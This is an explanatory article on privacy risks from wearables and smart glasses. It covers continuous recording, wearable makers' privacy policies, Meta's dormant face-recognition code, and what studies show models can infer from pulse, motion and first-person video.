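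Bystanders have no equivalent switch. Whether Meta keeps a picture of the person across the table depends on a setting in someone else's app.

### When the device records all day

The Nairobi case involved triggered capture, in which a press, a phrase or a mistake starts the recording. A device with continuous capture takes in every conversation within range, including those the wearer would never have thought worth recording. Unintended recording, which was an accident with the glasses, is part of such a device's normal operation.

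Recording pendants and wristbands already work this way with sound, and large companies have bought two of the best-known makers. In 2025, Amazon acquired Bee, whose wristband transcribes speech in real time. Bee said at the time that it discarded the audio but kept the text and what its software had learned about the wearer. Meta acquired Limitless in December 2025. It stopped selling the Limitless pendant, which kept both audio and transcripts, and promised existing owners at least a year of support. The Friend pendant sends what it hears through the phone to a cloud model, which writes messages back to the wearer. The company's 2025 privacy policy ruled out selling data for marketing but allowed the company to use it for research and personalisation.

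These takeovers show that recordings can outlast the company a wearer chose to trust. Someone who bought a Limitless pendant to avoid the large platforms became a Meta customer, and the colleagues whose meetings it had recorded had no say in either the purchase or the takeover.

Discarding the audio protects privacy less if a transcript is kept. An hour of uncompressed speech, at 16,000 two-byte measurements a second, takes up about 115 megabytes. A transcript of the same hour, at 150 words a minute, takes up about 54 kilobytes, roughly 2,000 times less. The transcript loses tone of voice and background noises, and it may contain errors, but it is cheap to store for decades. People used to have some protection because nobody had time to listen to a year of recordings, but software can search years of transcripts in seconds for a name or an illness.

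Meta has explored the same approach for vision. SiliconANGLE, citing the *Financial Times*, describes a prototype with a "super-sensing" feature that would capture images and sound continuously. The glasses would extract metadata for an AI model to query later, without keeping the images and sound themselves. This is meant to be less intrusive, but the metadata could include exact locations and device serial numbers. Meta's staff reportedly disagree about whether to train AI on the data. The company told the newspaper that it does not comment on internal prototypes, and a prototype may never go on sale. Still, *Meta looks to reassure AI users it can be trusted* (Hutchinson, 2026) interprets the company's September marketing as a way to win people over to an always-on recording device.

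Continuous capture could let a person with memory loss ask who visited yesterday, or a deaf person go back over a meeting. A record button can't fully replace it, because these uses depend on recording moments before anyone knows they will matter. Processing recordings on the device could reduce the data that reaches the manufacturer, but the wearer would still have a searchable record of everyone they had met.

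### Pulse, sleep and location

Watches and rings have recorded continuously for years, mostly without this kind of argument, because their readings concern the wearer and look unremarkable, such as a heart rate of 58 at three in the morning. But the maker still accumulates a long record of the wearer's sleep, exercise and movements, and its privacy policy sets out how long it may keep that record and who else may have it.

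*Privacy in consumer wearable technologies* (Doherty, Baldwin and colleagues, 2025) compared the privacy policies of 17 makers, including the ten largest by market share and some smaller companies. Two reviewers independently rated each policy on 24 criteria, giving one point for low risk, two for some concerns and three for high risk, so a maker's total could range from 24 to 72. Their ratings agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance, on which 1 is perfect) of 0.89. The table lists the criteria and, for the ratings that the study highlights, gives the number of makers in brackets.

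| Dimension | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Telling users about third parties' requests for data (8 high risk); reports on such requests (13 high risk); threat notification (9 high risk); no government ID needed to register (16 low risk) |
| Purposes of collection | Use of data; disclosure of what the maker collects (12 low risk); minimal collection (4 high risk); privacy by default (7 high risk); benefits to the user |
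| Data minimisation | Purpose limitation (9 low risk); user control over collection; retention |
| User control and rights | Settings that limit collection; control over targeted advertising (11 low risk); access to one's data (12 low risk); deletion (4 high risk) |
| Third-party sharing | Disclosure of what the maker shares, with whom and why |
| Security | Authentication; encryption; resistance to known exploits; internal oversight and audits; updates; a programme for reporting vulnerabilities (11 high risk) |
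| Breach notification | Telling users and authorities about a breach (10 high risk) |

Makers did best on features that wearers can see and use, such as downloading their own data or turning off targeted advertising, and worst on practices that wearers can't see. Most did not adequately report how often governments and others ask for data, and most had no clear process for telling people about a breach.

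Google had the lowest total risk score, 33, with 17 ratings of low risk, five of some concern and two of high risk. Xiaomi had the highest score, 60, and the most high-risk ratings, 16, followed by Wyze with 15 and Huawei with 14. Apple, Fitbit and Oura had only two high-risk ratings each. Whoop, which makes a fitness band, and Ultrahuman, which makes a ring, both sell to people who track their health closely, and both fell into the weakest of three groups.

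Doherty and colleagues also found more high-risk ratings than expected among makers from the Asia-Pacific region. This finding deserves little weight because Xiaomi and Huawei alone account for 30 of those ratings, and the test appears to treat each company's 24 ratings as independent, which they are not.

The totals are only a rough guide, because every criterion counts equally. Sharing with third parties, which many wearers would put first, is one criterion out of 24. Breach reporting counts twice, since the threat-notification criterion nearly repeats the last row of the table. Scores also depend on how well a company describes its practices, so a company that collects a great deal can score respectably, and one that does nothing wrong can score badly because it left a practice out. The study covers no maker of camera glasses apart from companies better known for other products, so there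 is no score to compare with Meta's terms. The makers had last updated these policies between May 2023 and April 2025, and they typically revise them every 9 to 15 months.

Doherty and colleagues regard the gap between policy and practice as their study's main limitation, and two of the companies that performed best in it, Apple and Google, illustrate that gap. In 2025, Apple settled a class action for $95 million over recordings Siri made when it was accidentally activated on watches and other devices. In 2022, Google agreed to pay $391.5 million to 40 US states, whose regulators had found that it kept tracking people's location after they switched off "Location History".

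Few wearers read the privacy policies, which averaged 6,113 words, or about 26 minutes of reading. Whoop's was 12,125 words long. The default settings therefore matter more than the text, and seven of the 17 makers were rated high risk on them.

End-to-end encryption protects data more firmly than a company's promise to keep it private. Most services encrypt data on its way to the server, but the maker holds the key and can read what arrives. With end-to-end encryption, only the wearer's devices hold the key, so the maker cannot read the data or show it to staff, and a hacker who breaks into the server cannot read it either. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, reviewed ten makers and found that only Apple offers this for health data, according to CyberInsider. The review relied on policies and the companies' replies and did not include a technical audit.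 Because the server cannot read end-to-end encrypted data, the watch or phone has to calculate results such as sleep scores itself.

Without such encryption, wearers have to trust what the maker says about who has access. In August 2025 Oura announced work with the US Department of Defense and the data-analytics firm Palantir, and many owners of its rings feared that the government would get their readings. Oura's chief executive denied that the work gave the government or any third party access to individual users' health information, according to *New Framework Needed*. That account doesn't contradict the denial, but owners had no way to check it.

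Linked apps add copies of a wearer's readings. In 2021 a breach at a platform that let people combine their health and fitness data exposed 61 million records of Fitbit and Apple users, although neither company's own systems had failed. A wearer who closes their account with a watch maker may therefore still have years of readings stored with a running app, an insurer's rewards scheme or a service they tried once and forgot. They may have to ask each of these separately to delete the data.

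## Can smart glasses identify a stranger?

Software can sometimes identify a stranger in a video by comparing their face with photos that already have names attached. In 2024, two students did this with Ray-Ban Meta glasses and online services that anyone could use. Meta has since built most of a face-recognition system for its glasses but has not released it. What such a system can reveal depends heavily on whose faces it has for comparison.

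### How face recognition works

*Meta's smart glasses companion app ships a complete, dormant face-recognition pipeline* (Buchodi, 2026) describes the software Meta had placed in the phone app for its glasses. The software's parts follow the same order as those of most face-recognition systems.

A small model first finds any faces in the picture. A second model crops each face and straightens it, so that the eyes and mouth are in roughly the same place in every crop. A third, much larger model turns the crop into a face template, which in Meta's version is a list of 2,048 numbers. No single number represents the width of the nose or the colour of the eyes. Developers train this third model on many photos of the same people, adjusting it until two pictures of one person produce similar lists and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones.

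The software then compares the new template with a gallery of stored templates, which usually come with names. Meta's app compared templates using cosine similarity. Because the model scales every template to the same length, the software can calculate this by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. A total of 1 means the templates are identical, and a total near 0 means they have little in common.

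Two photos of the same person almost never score exactly 1, because the light, the angle and the person's age all change the template. The developer therefore sets a threshold above which a score counts as a match. Raising the threshold rejects more lookalikes but also misses more real matches, particularly when the face is in shadow or half turned away, as often happens with smart glasses.

A phone that unlocks for its owner performs verification by comparing one face with one stored template. Naming a stranger requires identification. The software has no claimed identity to check, so it has to compare the face with everyone in a gallery of stored faces, and each person in the gallery adds another chance of a false match.

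### Why the gallery matters

Suppose a system wrongly matches two different people once in every million comparisons. If a wearer with 500 contacts in the gallery looks at a stranger, the software makes 500 comparisons. The chance of a false match is about 500 in a million, or 0.05%, or one stranger in 2,000. With 10 million people in the gallery, the software would return about ten false matches for the same stranger.

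The table extends the example. The error rate is an assumption, but the storage figures are based on the 8,192-byte template files that Buchodi found.

| People in the gallery | False matches per stranger | Error rate needed to limit false matches to one stranger in 2,000 | Storage for the templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (verification) | 0.000001 | 1 in 2,000 | 8 kilobytes |
| 500 | 0.0005 | 1 in 1 million | 4 megabytes |
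| 10 million | 10 | 1 in 20 billion | 82 gigabytes |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 1 in 2 trillion | 8 terabytes |

Even a small gallery will produce mistakes if the wearer meets enough people. Three US senators wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that a wearer may pass hundreds or even thousands of people in a day (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). At 1,000 faces a day, the gallery of 500 contacts would give a false alert about every two days. Real errors are also spread unevenly, because siblings resemble each other more than strangers do, and a model may confuse people from some ethnic groups more often than people from others. The senators asked Meta whether it tests for such differences.

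Searches of large photo galleries produce more errors, but they are also more dangerous because the stranger is more likely to be in the gallery. Any name returned for someone who isn't in it is wrong. If a search returns the right person along with ten wrong ones, the user can look through all eleven photos in a minute, and the right one will probably be near the top. A caption that mentions a city or an employer makes the choice easier.

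The gallery matters at least as much as the glasses. The glasses take the same picture in every row of the table, and the gallery determines whether the wearer gets the name of a friend, the name of almost anyone or a wrong name.

### The Harvard demonstration

In 2024, two Harvard students streamed video from Ray-Ban Meta glasses and matched the faces to public information, according to Android Authority's *Meta could soon bring facial recognition to its smart glasses* (2026). Their project, I-XRAY, used PimEyes, a search engine with a very large gallery that finds photos of a similar face across the web. The students then looked up the people in public databases. Together, these searches gave them names, phone numbers and home addresses.

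*Your Glasses Shouldn't Be Able to Dox Me* (Collins, 2026) reports that they also found workplaces and relatives. In several cases they approached the person and confirmed the details in conversation without revealing how they had got them. They tried the system on the Boston subway and posted a video that spread widely, though they said they would not release the software.

Confirming the details face to face is a reasonable check that those matches were right. But a video of successes doesn't show how often the search failed, or how many people had too few photos online for it to work. The students proved that ordinary people could identify some strangers this way, and that was enough to cause alarm.

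MacRumors' *Meta Plans 'Name Tag' Facial Recognition for Ray-Ban Smart Glasses* (2026) reports that Meta responded by pointing to the capture light, but a bystander cannot tell from the light that someone is looking up where they live.

Meta could fairly have argued instead that the glasses didn't recognise anyone. They took the picture, and other companies supplied the photos it was matched against and the home addresses. A phone photo would have worked in the same search, though it is harder to take unnoticed. Meta therefore can't prevent this kind of identification just by leaving face recognition out of its own app. Limits on face search engines and on the sale of home addresses would do more to prevent it.

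### Meta plans its own version

Facebook, now Meta, began using face recognition in 2010 to identify people in users' photos without their knowledge or consent, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), a research and campaign group in Washington. Road to VR's *Meta’s Reported Plan to Add Facial Recognition to Smart Glasses* notes that the company ended the system in November 2021 and said it would delete the face templates of more than a billion users. It had also paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit under Illinois's biometric privacy law. According to MacRumors, Meta considered face recognition for its first Ray-Ban glasses too, but left it out because of technical difficulties and ethical concerns.

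On 13 February 2026, *The New York Times* reported that Meta planned to bring the technology back. Its reporters had spoken to four people involved and seen an internal document from May 2025. The feature, which Meta called Name Tag or NameTag, would let a wearer identify people in view and get information about them from the assistant. Zuckerberg reportedly wanted it to set the glasses apart from competitors' and make the assistant more useful.

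The document proposed offering the feature first to attendees of a conference for the blind, and then to the general public. The conference release never happened. The document acknowledged safety and privacy risks, and recommended a launch "during a dynamic political environment", when the civil society groups most likely to attack Meta would be busy with other concerns. This passage did Meta considerable damage because it suggests that staff expected serious objections and hoped to avoid them rather than answer them.

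Meta had not decided whose faces its glasses would recognise. Pixel Envy's *Meta Plans to Add Facial Recognition to Its Smart Glasses* quotes two options from the *Times* report. The glasses could recognise only people the wearer already knows through a Meta platform, or also strangers with a public account on a service such as Instagram. Two people familiar with the plans said that neither option would be a universal tool for identifying people.

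Pixel Envy doubts that the second option would be much narrower than that. Instagram has more than three billion monthly users, and even though many accounts are private or belong to businesses, a large share of the people a wearer meets could be identifiable. If a third of those users had a public account with a usable photo of their face, the gallery would contain a billion people, as in the last row of the table, making the second option a different product from the first despite the shared name.

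Meta told the *Times* that it was "still thinking through options" and would take a thoughtful approach before releasing anything. It added that some products of this type were already on the market.

On the day of the report, EPIC asked the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection regulator, to investigate. In February, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) told Meta that its staff had misjudged critics if they had counted on them being distracted. In March, the Consumer Federation of America (2026) published a letter in which 64 organisations stressed that the feature would harm people whether or not they used Meta's products. The three senators wrote in the same month. On 13 April, EPIC joined more than 70 groups, led by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), in another letter calling on Meta to "immediately halt and publicly disavow" the plan, according to Biometric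 Update's *Meta urged to halt facial recognition glasses rollout, disclose law enforcement ties*.

### The code in the app

On 4 June 2026, *WIRED* reported that much of the system was already on people's phones. It had found unused face-recognition code in Meta AI, the app that connects the glasses to a phone. *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the code had been there since January and that the app was on 50 million phones. Most of those phones presumably belonged to people without the glasses, since Meta had sold far fewer pairs. *Meta's smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (Horne, 2026), also published on 4 June, reported that the feature did not appear to be switched on.

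Buchodi published a separate analysis that day and went further by running the code. The researcher gave the app a 1970 portrait of the philosopher Michel Foucault and ran the whole process twice:

- With an empty gallery, the app found no match and showed no alert. It saved the cropped face and its template in a folder called "NameTagsPending".
- With one template in the gallery, the app found a match and showed the alert "Person recognized", followed by Foucault's name. It saved nothing to the folder.

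The first result is more worrying for bystanders, because the system kept more data about people it failed to recognise than about people it knew. The app did not encrypt the saved files, and they survived a restart of the phone. Because the files included both a face and its template, Meta or the wearer could have identified the person later, once a name became available. Buchodi interprets the folder's name as referring to faces yet to be named, which seems right, although only Meta knows what it intended to do with them.

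Buchodi acknowledges the test's limits. The researcher started the process directly with a photo, so the test doesn't show that the system was running for ordinary users. The screen that should have opened from the alert was missing. Meta could remotely fill the part of the app that held the gallery, but Buchodi never saw Meta send any names or faces there. The test used one portrait and one stored template, so it shows only that the parts worked together, not how often the system would misidentify people in a crowded street.

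EFF confirmed that the code was there by examining the app without running it. It called the code "present and active", whereas most reports called it dormant. EFF also cites a researcher who added a face to the gallery by connecting the phone to a computer. The glasses then detected that face when it came into view. Both "active" and "dormant" are defensible, because the system worked for someone with the skill to trigger it but Meta had not made it available to customers.

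Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, said the feature was purely exploratory and that Meta had made no final decision. According to PetaPixel's *Meta Removes Facial Recognition Code from Ray-Ban Smart Glasses App* (2026), he also said the company could not explain how the system would work because "the feature does not exist". That is true only in the sense that customers could not use it. Buchodi had found three working models, totaling about 100 megabytes, along with a gallery and an alert.

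According to Techopedia, Meta also said it was not building a central database of faces. But it declined to answer ten questions from *WIRED*, including whether it had already created the face profiles that NameTag would use, how long the app would keep unrecognised faces and whether those would ever go to Meta's servers. The answers would have made it much easier to judge how risky the design was.

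EFF found that Meta's app update of 5 June, a day after the *WIRED* report, removed the models, the databases and the code for the alerts. Constantin reports that Meta denied any connection between the update and the report. This is possible, since companies often prepare updates more than a day ahead, but the code had been in the app for about five months when the report came out.

Meta could still bring the system back. The app had downloaded the models from Meta's servers, and a later version could do so again without any change to the glasses. Meta would not tell *WIRED* whether it planned to revive NameTag, or what had happened to any data from internal testing.

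Meta has not dropped the idea either. *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in July the company's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told the journalist Nicholas Thompson that it was exploring several uses for face recognition, including help for visually impaired people. In August, *Meta Patents AI Glasses to Use Facial Recognition to Identify People* (Cox, 2026) described a newly published Meta patent filing. The system would recognise the people in view, save a clip whenever one of them does something, such as picking up an object, and assemble the clips into a highlight reel of an event such as a dinner party.

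The patent application is weak evidence of Meta's current plans. Companies patent many things they never build, and patent offices usually publish applications about 18 months after filing, so this one probably predates the June controversy. At its Connect event in September, Meta presented glasses without cameras, which Techsponential's *Meta Connect 2026* (2026) describes as the company's answer to privacy concerns. These glasses cannot identify anyone's face, but Meta still sells the models with cameras.

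### Who would benefit?

Smart glasses could make social life much easier for people who have trouble recognising others by quietly giving them the right name. A blind person often doesn't know that a friend has come into the room until the friend speaks. People with prosopagnosia, or face blindness, can see a face but struggle to recognise it, and may walk past a close colleague in the supermarket. Some people with dementia forget the names and faces of their own relatives. Glasses suit this task because their camera already points at the person in front of the wearer.

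Critics of NameTag mostly accept that face recognition could help blind and visually impaired people. The senators acknowledge that the benefits may be real. Pixel Envy does not dismiss them, but calls it cynical to release the feature as an accessibility aid before giving it to everyone. That may fairly describe Meta's motives, but the feature would help a blind wearer just as much whatever those motives were.

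Accuracy matters more for blind wearers than for sighted ones. A blind person who hears the wrong name can't catch the mistake by looking at the face, and might start a private conversation with the wrong man. The software would need a strict threshold for declaring a match, and should probably give no name when it is unsure.

Most of these uses need only a small gallery. A wearer with face blindness wants to recognise relatives, friends and colleagues, perhaps a few hundred people in all. Sighted people don't automatically learn strangers' names either, so accessibility is a weak reason for a gallery of public Instagram accounts.

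An opt-in gallery would go further by including only people who had agreed to be in it. A Facebook connection is a poor substitute for that agreement, since many people accepted friend requests years ago without thinking about face recognition. If wearers could upload photos themselves, Meta would have to trust them to ask first, and the senators asked how Meta would check that they had. A safer design would let each friend add their own face for a particular wearer and remove it later. But the wearer would have to explain the system to everyone, and the colleague they most need to recognise might refuse.

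### What would a contacts-only gallery solve?

Glasses that recognised only the wearer's contacts could not name a passer-by with no connection to the wearer. That limit would address much of the concern about strangers. EPIC warns that wearers could identify and blackmail patients, follow members of a religious group to their place of worship or expose protesters. The senators add that federal agencies already use face recognition on people at lawful protests. A hostile stranger filming a march would be able to name few of the marchers from their own contacts. Most people would keep the anonymity they have usually had in public, and could still sit in a café or ride a train without the person opposite learning who they were.

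It does much less for people in danger from someone they know. In a petition against NameTag quoted by Road to VR, the ACLU warned of the risk to survivors of domestic violence and stalking. An abusive former partner may well have the survivor among his contacts, or have hundreds of photos of her to upload. He would recognise her himself if he saw her, but software can check every face in a busy station for hours, including those at the edge of his view. If he could share the gallery, friends who had never met her could look for her too. An opt-in system from which she could remove herself would help if she knew about it and he could not add her again.

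A smaller gallery would not stop the glasses from scanning strangers either. The software has to make a template of a face and compare it with the gallery to determine whether the face belongs to a stranger, so it processes every face in view. EFF makes this point about the code in Meta's app. The wearer would not see a stranger's name, but the stranger's template would exist, at least briefly. The harm depends on what the app does with the template. An app that deleted it within a second would intrude far less than the version Buchodi tested, which kept unmatched faces.

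The stranger could not tell these designs apart. Techopedia notes that people would not know whether the glasses had scanned them or saved the result, and might be unable to object. If Meta treated NameTag like its other AI features, the capture light on newer models would stay off.

EPIC argues that even if each wearer sees only a few names, Meta could use the glasses to track people, including those who have never had an account. If each of the 7 million pairs sold in 2025 had a gallery of 500 contacts, they would hold 3.5 billion templates, with many people appearing in dozens of galleries. Each wearer would see matches only from their own 500 contacts, but if Meta received every match with a time and place, it could follow a person from one pair of glasses to the next.

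Keeping the templates and matches on the phone would prevent this. That is technically easy for a small gallery, which takes up about as much space as a single photo. It would also make a later expansion harder to hide, because a phone can't store 8 terabytes of templates, so the glasses would have to start sending faces to a server. Outside researchers could look for that traffic, much as they found the code in June. They would have to keep checking, since Meta could change the gallery with a software update long after people had bought the glasses only to identify their friends.

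## What do pulse, motion and first-person video reveal about the wearer?

Software can infer a good deal about a wearer without the gallery of known faces it needs to match a face template to a name. From a few weeks of pulse and motion readings, a model can predict the wearer's sex and age and, less reliably, whether they smoke, take heart medication or are pregnant. The largest studies come from Apple and Google, which have recordings from hundreds of thousands of people.

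### How a model gets from readings to traits

Watch makers hold billions of hours of readings but know the health and habits of relatively few wearers. Researchers therefore train in two steps. They first pretrain a large model on the readings alone. They then train a small classifier for each trait, using data from wearers who have filled in a questionnaire or shared their medical records.

*Beyond Sensor Data* (Erturk, Kamran and colleagues, 2025) uses data from 161,855 volunteers in a heart study that Apple sponsors. Its model works from 27 everyday measures, such as steps, resting heart rate, walking speed and calories burned, rather than raw pulse or motion signals. An Apple Watch or iPhone already calculates most of these measures.

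The model takes in one week at a time, as a table with a row for each of the 168 hours. Each row holds the 27 measures and 27 markers showing which of them are missing. The model compresses this table into a list of 256 numbers. During pretraining, the software picked two weeks from the same person, dropped about a quarter of the hours and adjusted the model to produce similar lists for both weeks. It also adjusted the model to produce less similar lists for different people. Face recognition developers train their models on photos in much the same way.

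To tell people apart, the model has to keep whatever is distinctive about their weeks, including the effects of age, illness and habit, even though this process uses no labels for smoking or pregnancy. The second step then only has to find those effects in the list of 256 numbers. For smoking, the software learns a weight for each number, multiplies each number by its weight, and adds the results to get a score. Another set of weights gives a score for diabetes.

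Training a classifier to infer another trait takes little computing. Pretraining the final model took 16 hours on eight data-centre chips, and each classifier takes far less. Apple's model needs only the summaries that wearers see in their apps, so a company that deleted the raw signals, as European privacy authorities recommend, could still infer new traits later.

### What Apple's models can infer

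Erturk and colleagues compared their behavioural model with an earlier Apple model that uses the pulse wave itself, and also combined the two. They scored each model and the combination with AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random person with the trait higher than a random person without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Their baseline used each wearer's age, sex and body mass index (BMI), plus the average and variation of each of the 27 measures.

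| Trait | Baseline | Behavioural model | Pulse model | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy | 0.804 | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.921 |
| Heart failure | 0.824 | 0.858 | 0.865 | 0.889 |
| Current smoking | 0.777 | 0.843 | 0.859 | 0.881 |
| Diabetes (from questionnaire) | 0.814 | 0.826 | 0.866 | 0.872 |
| Taking beta-blockers | 0.800 | 0.825 | 0.789 | 0.844 |
| Depression, ever diagnosed | 0.728 | 0.764 | 0.781 | 0.799 |
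| Recent respiratory infection | 0.632 | 0.749 | 0.730 | 0.763 |
| Taking anti-anxiety medication | 0.693 | 0.729 | 0.748 | 0.761 |
| Asthma | 0.621 | 0.623 | 0.648 | 0.649 |

Heart failure is rare in young people, so a company that knows a customer's age can already make a fair guess about who has it, as the baseline column shows. The sensors still add information. Among people over 47, for whom age helps much less, the baseline falls to 0.593, while the pulse model scores 0.889.

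Beta-blockers slow the heart all day, which shows in the hourly averages that one model uses. The other model uses the pulse wave, which the watch records only a few times a day. Pregnancy changes both a woman's circulation and the way she walks and exercises, which probably explains why combining the models helps so much in detecting it.

Privacy matters most in the first few weeks of a pregnancy, before the woman has told anyone, but the pregnancy score does not show how well the model does then. The score pools every week from nine months before the birth to one month after it, across 430 pregnancies, and many of those weeks fall late in pregnancy, when the woman's colleagues can already see that she is pregnant. The combined model scored only 0.713 for Black women, against 0.926 for white women. But the test group of Black women had only about 50 pregnant weeks, which could have come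 from one or two pregnancies, so the true figure for Black women could be much higher or lower.

The smoking score is also hard to interpret. It is 0.881 overall but only 0.80 to 0.82 within each of three age groups. Age could explain some of that gap, though smoking rates didn't differ much between the groups. I think the lower figures are the better guide to what the sensors add.

### How precisely can a pulse give away age?

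Arteries stiffen with age. Part of each pulse wave bounces back from the lower body, and in stiffer arteries it returns sooner, which moves the second bump in the pulse signal closer to the first. A model can detect this change and others like it.

Miller, Futoma and colleagues (2025), in *A wearable-based aging clock associates with disease and behavior*, used such changes to build PpgAge, an ageing clock that estimates age from the body's signals. They had wrist recordings from 213,593 participants in the same Apple study, covering more than 149 million days. The average error was 2.43 years for healthy participants, a figure quoted in *Benchmarking Open-Source PPG Foundation Models for Biological Age Prediction* (Brag, 2026), and about 3.2 years in the general cohort.

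Most makers already ask for a date of birth, so an age estimated from the pulse reveals less than the gap between that estimate and the wearer's actual age. Miller and colleagues found that an estimate above the actual age is associated with heart failure and diabetes, and helps to predict new heart disease. The gap is also associated with smoking, exercise and sleep, and it rises sharply during pregnancy. A chart of one woman's gap over a year might therefore suggest a pregnancy, even if nobody designed the device to detect one.

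Karpurapu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Data-hugging shields proprietary AI models from research that could disprove them*, doubt that a pulse can reveal age so precisely. They trained their own models on finger recordings from about 170,000 people in UK Biobank, a large British health study. Their best model was off by 5.24 years on average, compared with 6.98 years for guessing the average age every time. They found that arterial stiffness varies widely among people of the same age, and some people decades apart in age have almost identical pulse waves. Apple has released neither the data nor the model, so outsiders cannot check for mistakes such as information about age leaking into the inputs.

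Leakage is a fair concern for the behavioural model because Apple's software uses age and sex to calculate some of the model's 27 measures, as Erturk and colleagues acknowledge. It is a less obvious explanation for the results of a model that uses only the pulse wave.

The UK Biobank test was also much harder because it had one pulse wave per person, from a recording lasting seconds, whereas Apple had recordings spread over months or years. Averaging over a long period seems to matter a lot. Brag reports that heart rate and its variability alone, collected over 30 days, brought Apple's error down to 6.1 years. In Brag's own test on 906 surgical patients, the same measures from ten-second recordings gave an error of 11.5 years, barely better than guessing, though anaesthesia and illness would also have made those patients' ages harder to estimate.

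Other studies report results between these. *Vascular age estimation using a consumer wearable sleep tracker* reports an error of 7.25 years for an Oura ring worn overnight by 160 healthy adults, and 6.28 years for a clinical fingertip sensor. *Physiological Waveform Features Based Aging Clocks Associate with Cardiovascular Disease* reports an error of 5.90 years for an aging clock built from clinical pulse recordings.

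Nobody outside Apple has matched its 2.43-year error in estimating age, but an estimate that is off by six years is still accurate enough for an advertiser or insurer that wants to know whether someone is nearer 30 or 60.

Someone who obtained a stranger's readings would still need a suitable model to estimate the person's age from them. Brag tested a model that other researchers had trained on 212,231 people in UK Biobank. Applied directly to the surgical patients, it was off by 11.5 years, while guessing the average age for everyone was off by 11.9. It placed every patient between 38 and 67, although their real ages ranged from 18 to 92. This is less of a problem for a manufacturer with its own devices and millions of users than for a thief.

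### Why sex is easier to infer than smoking

*WavesFM* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google and two universities, reports similar results with different devices. The researchers pretrained a model on raw pulse and motion signals. Its first part, trained on data from 324,000 people, summarises 15-second snippets. Its second part models how those summaries change over a week, in five-minute steps. The researchers trained this second part by hiding most of the week and having it fill in the gaps, which it can do only by learning daily and weekly rhythms.

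The researchers then tested the model on 58 traits in volunteers from a Fitbit study of high blood pressure, and repeated the test with only a tenth of the labelled training data.

| Trait | AUROC with all training labels | AUROC with a tenth of them |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.996 | 0.992 |
| Aged 50 or over | 0.959 | 0.951 |
| Obesity | 0.928 | 0.913 |
| Frequent drinking | 0.833 | 0.781 |
| Current smoking | 0.784 | 0.765 |
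| Always adding salt to food | 0.605 | 0.593 |

Most scores in the second column barely drop with only a tenth of the labels, so a company needs to know little about its customers to start guessing about them.

Sex and age affect heart size, artery stiffness and stride length, which leave traces in every hour of data, so a model can average out the noise over thousands of readings. The age and sex labels are also reliable, because people know both.

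Habits have weaker and less regular effects on sensor data. A few drinks may raise the pulse and disturb sleep for a night, but so may a fever or a new baby. The labels are also less reliable, because people may understate how much they drink, and a questionnaire's cutoff between frequent and occasional drinkers separates some people whose habits are nearly identical. Salting food probably has almost no effect that a wrist sensor could detect.

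The results for alcohol support this explanation. When Cao and colleagues averaged the 15-second snippets and ignored their order, the score was only 0.661. It rose to 0.833 when the model used the whole week in sequence. Frequent drinking seems to show up more in the rhythm of someone's days and nights than in any single heartbeat. Obesity, by contrast, changes the shape of the pulse wave, and a version of the model given only summaries such as heart rate was much worse at detecting it.

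Wearing the device less offers little protection. Across all 58 traits, the average score was 0.767 using data from the full week, 0.761 using only weekends and 0.742 using only the hours from midnight to 6 a.m. A ring worn only to track sleep can therefore reveal nearly as much as a watch worn all the time.

### What a flag means for one person

An AUROC measures how well a classifier separates people who have a trait from those who don't. It doesn't give the chance that a particular person has the trait, which also depends on how common it is.

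Suppose 10,000 people wear a watch and 500 of them (5%) have some trait. A test that flags 80% of people with the trait (its sensitivity) and clears 80% of people without it (its specificity) would correctly flag 400 people and wrongly flag 1,900 of the other 9,500. Only about 17% of its 2,300 flags would be right.

These numbers are realistic. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, 80% sensitivity and specificity correspond to an AUROC of about 0.88, which is what Apple's combined model achieved for smoking. About 7% of the volunteers it was tested on smoked. About 1% reported heart failure, and at that rate a test with 80% sensitivity and specificity would be right about only one in 26 of the people it flagged.

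About five out of six wearers flagged this way would not be smokers, so a flag is poor evidence that any one of them smokes.

It works well for sorting a population. A company that wanted to reach the 500 wearers with the trait could contact 2,300 people instead of 10,000 and find 80% of them. The trait is three and a half times as common in the flagged group as among wearers in general, while only about 1.3% of the unflagged group has it. That is accurate enough for an advertiser, because a wasted advert costs almost nothing. An insurer could make money by charging the flagged group more, even though most people in that group don't have the habit.

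The company can also set a stricter threshold. Under the same bell-curve assumption, raising specificity to 98% would produce about 370 flags, nearly half of them correct, but would miss almost two-thirds of the people with the trait. If other information already puts the chance that a woman is pregnant at 50%, a flag from the original test raises it to 80%.

The wrong flags are also a privacy problem. The 1,900 people wrongly flagged may see adverts, prices or questions that make no sense to them, and they cannot correct a guess they don't know about.

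### What wrist and leg movements reveal

Motion sensors can also pick up what the hands are doing. In 2016, researchers at Binghamton University and the Stevens Institute of Technology showed that wrist movements could reveal a PIN. They recorded about 5,000 entries by 20 adults on three kinds of keypad. Their software got the PIN right on the first guess about 80% of the time and within three guesses more than 90% of the time.

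The attack required the wearer to type with the hand that had the device on, and the attacker needed the detailed motion signal, not a daily step count. Many people wear a watch on the wrist they don't type with, and contactless payment has made typing a PIN less common. The study is now mainly useful as an example of a sensor capturing information its maker didn't intend it to.

Even step counts can reveal personal information. *You Are How You Walk* (Surma, Rahman and colleagues, 2023) analysed a week of data from 997 residents of a German city who wore a small thigh sensor that counted their steps in 15-second intervals. These counts were enough to infer sex and whether someone was over 55, but not education level. Earlier work had needed more than 250 days of daily totals. The same attack might work less well with data from a watch, which probably counts steps less accurately because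 people wave their arms while sitting down.

### What first-person video gives away

Camera glasses point away from the wearer, so a clip seldom shows the wearer's face and can feel safe to share. In *EgoPrivacy*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured what such clips reveal about the wearer. They used 5,625 clips from more than 800 people doing various activities, and tested their models again on 4,000 clips that 112 other people had filmed at home. Both collections also include video of the same activities from outside cameras.

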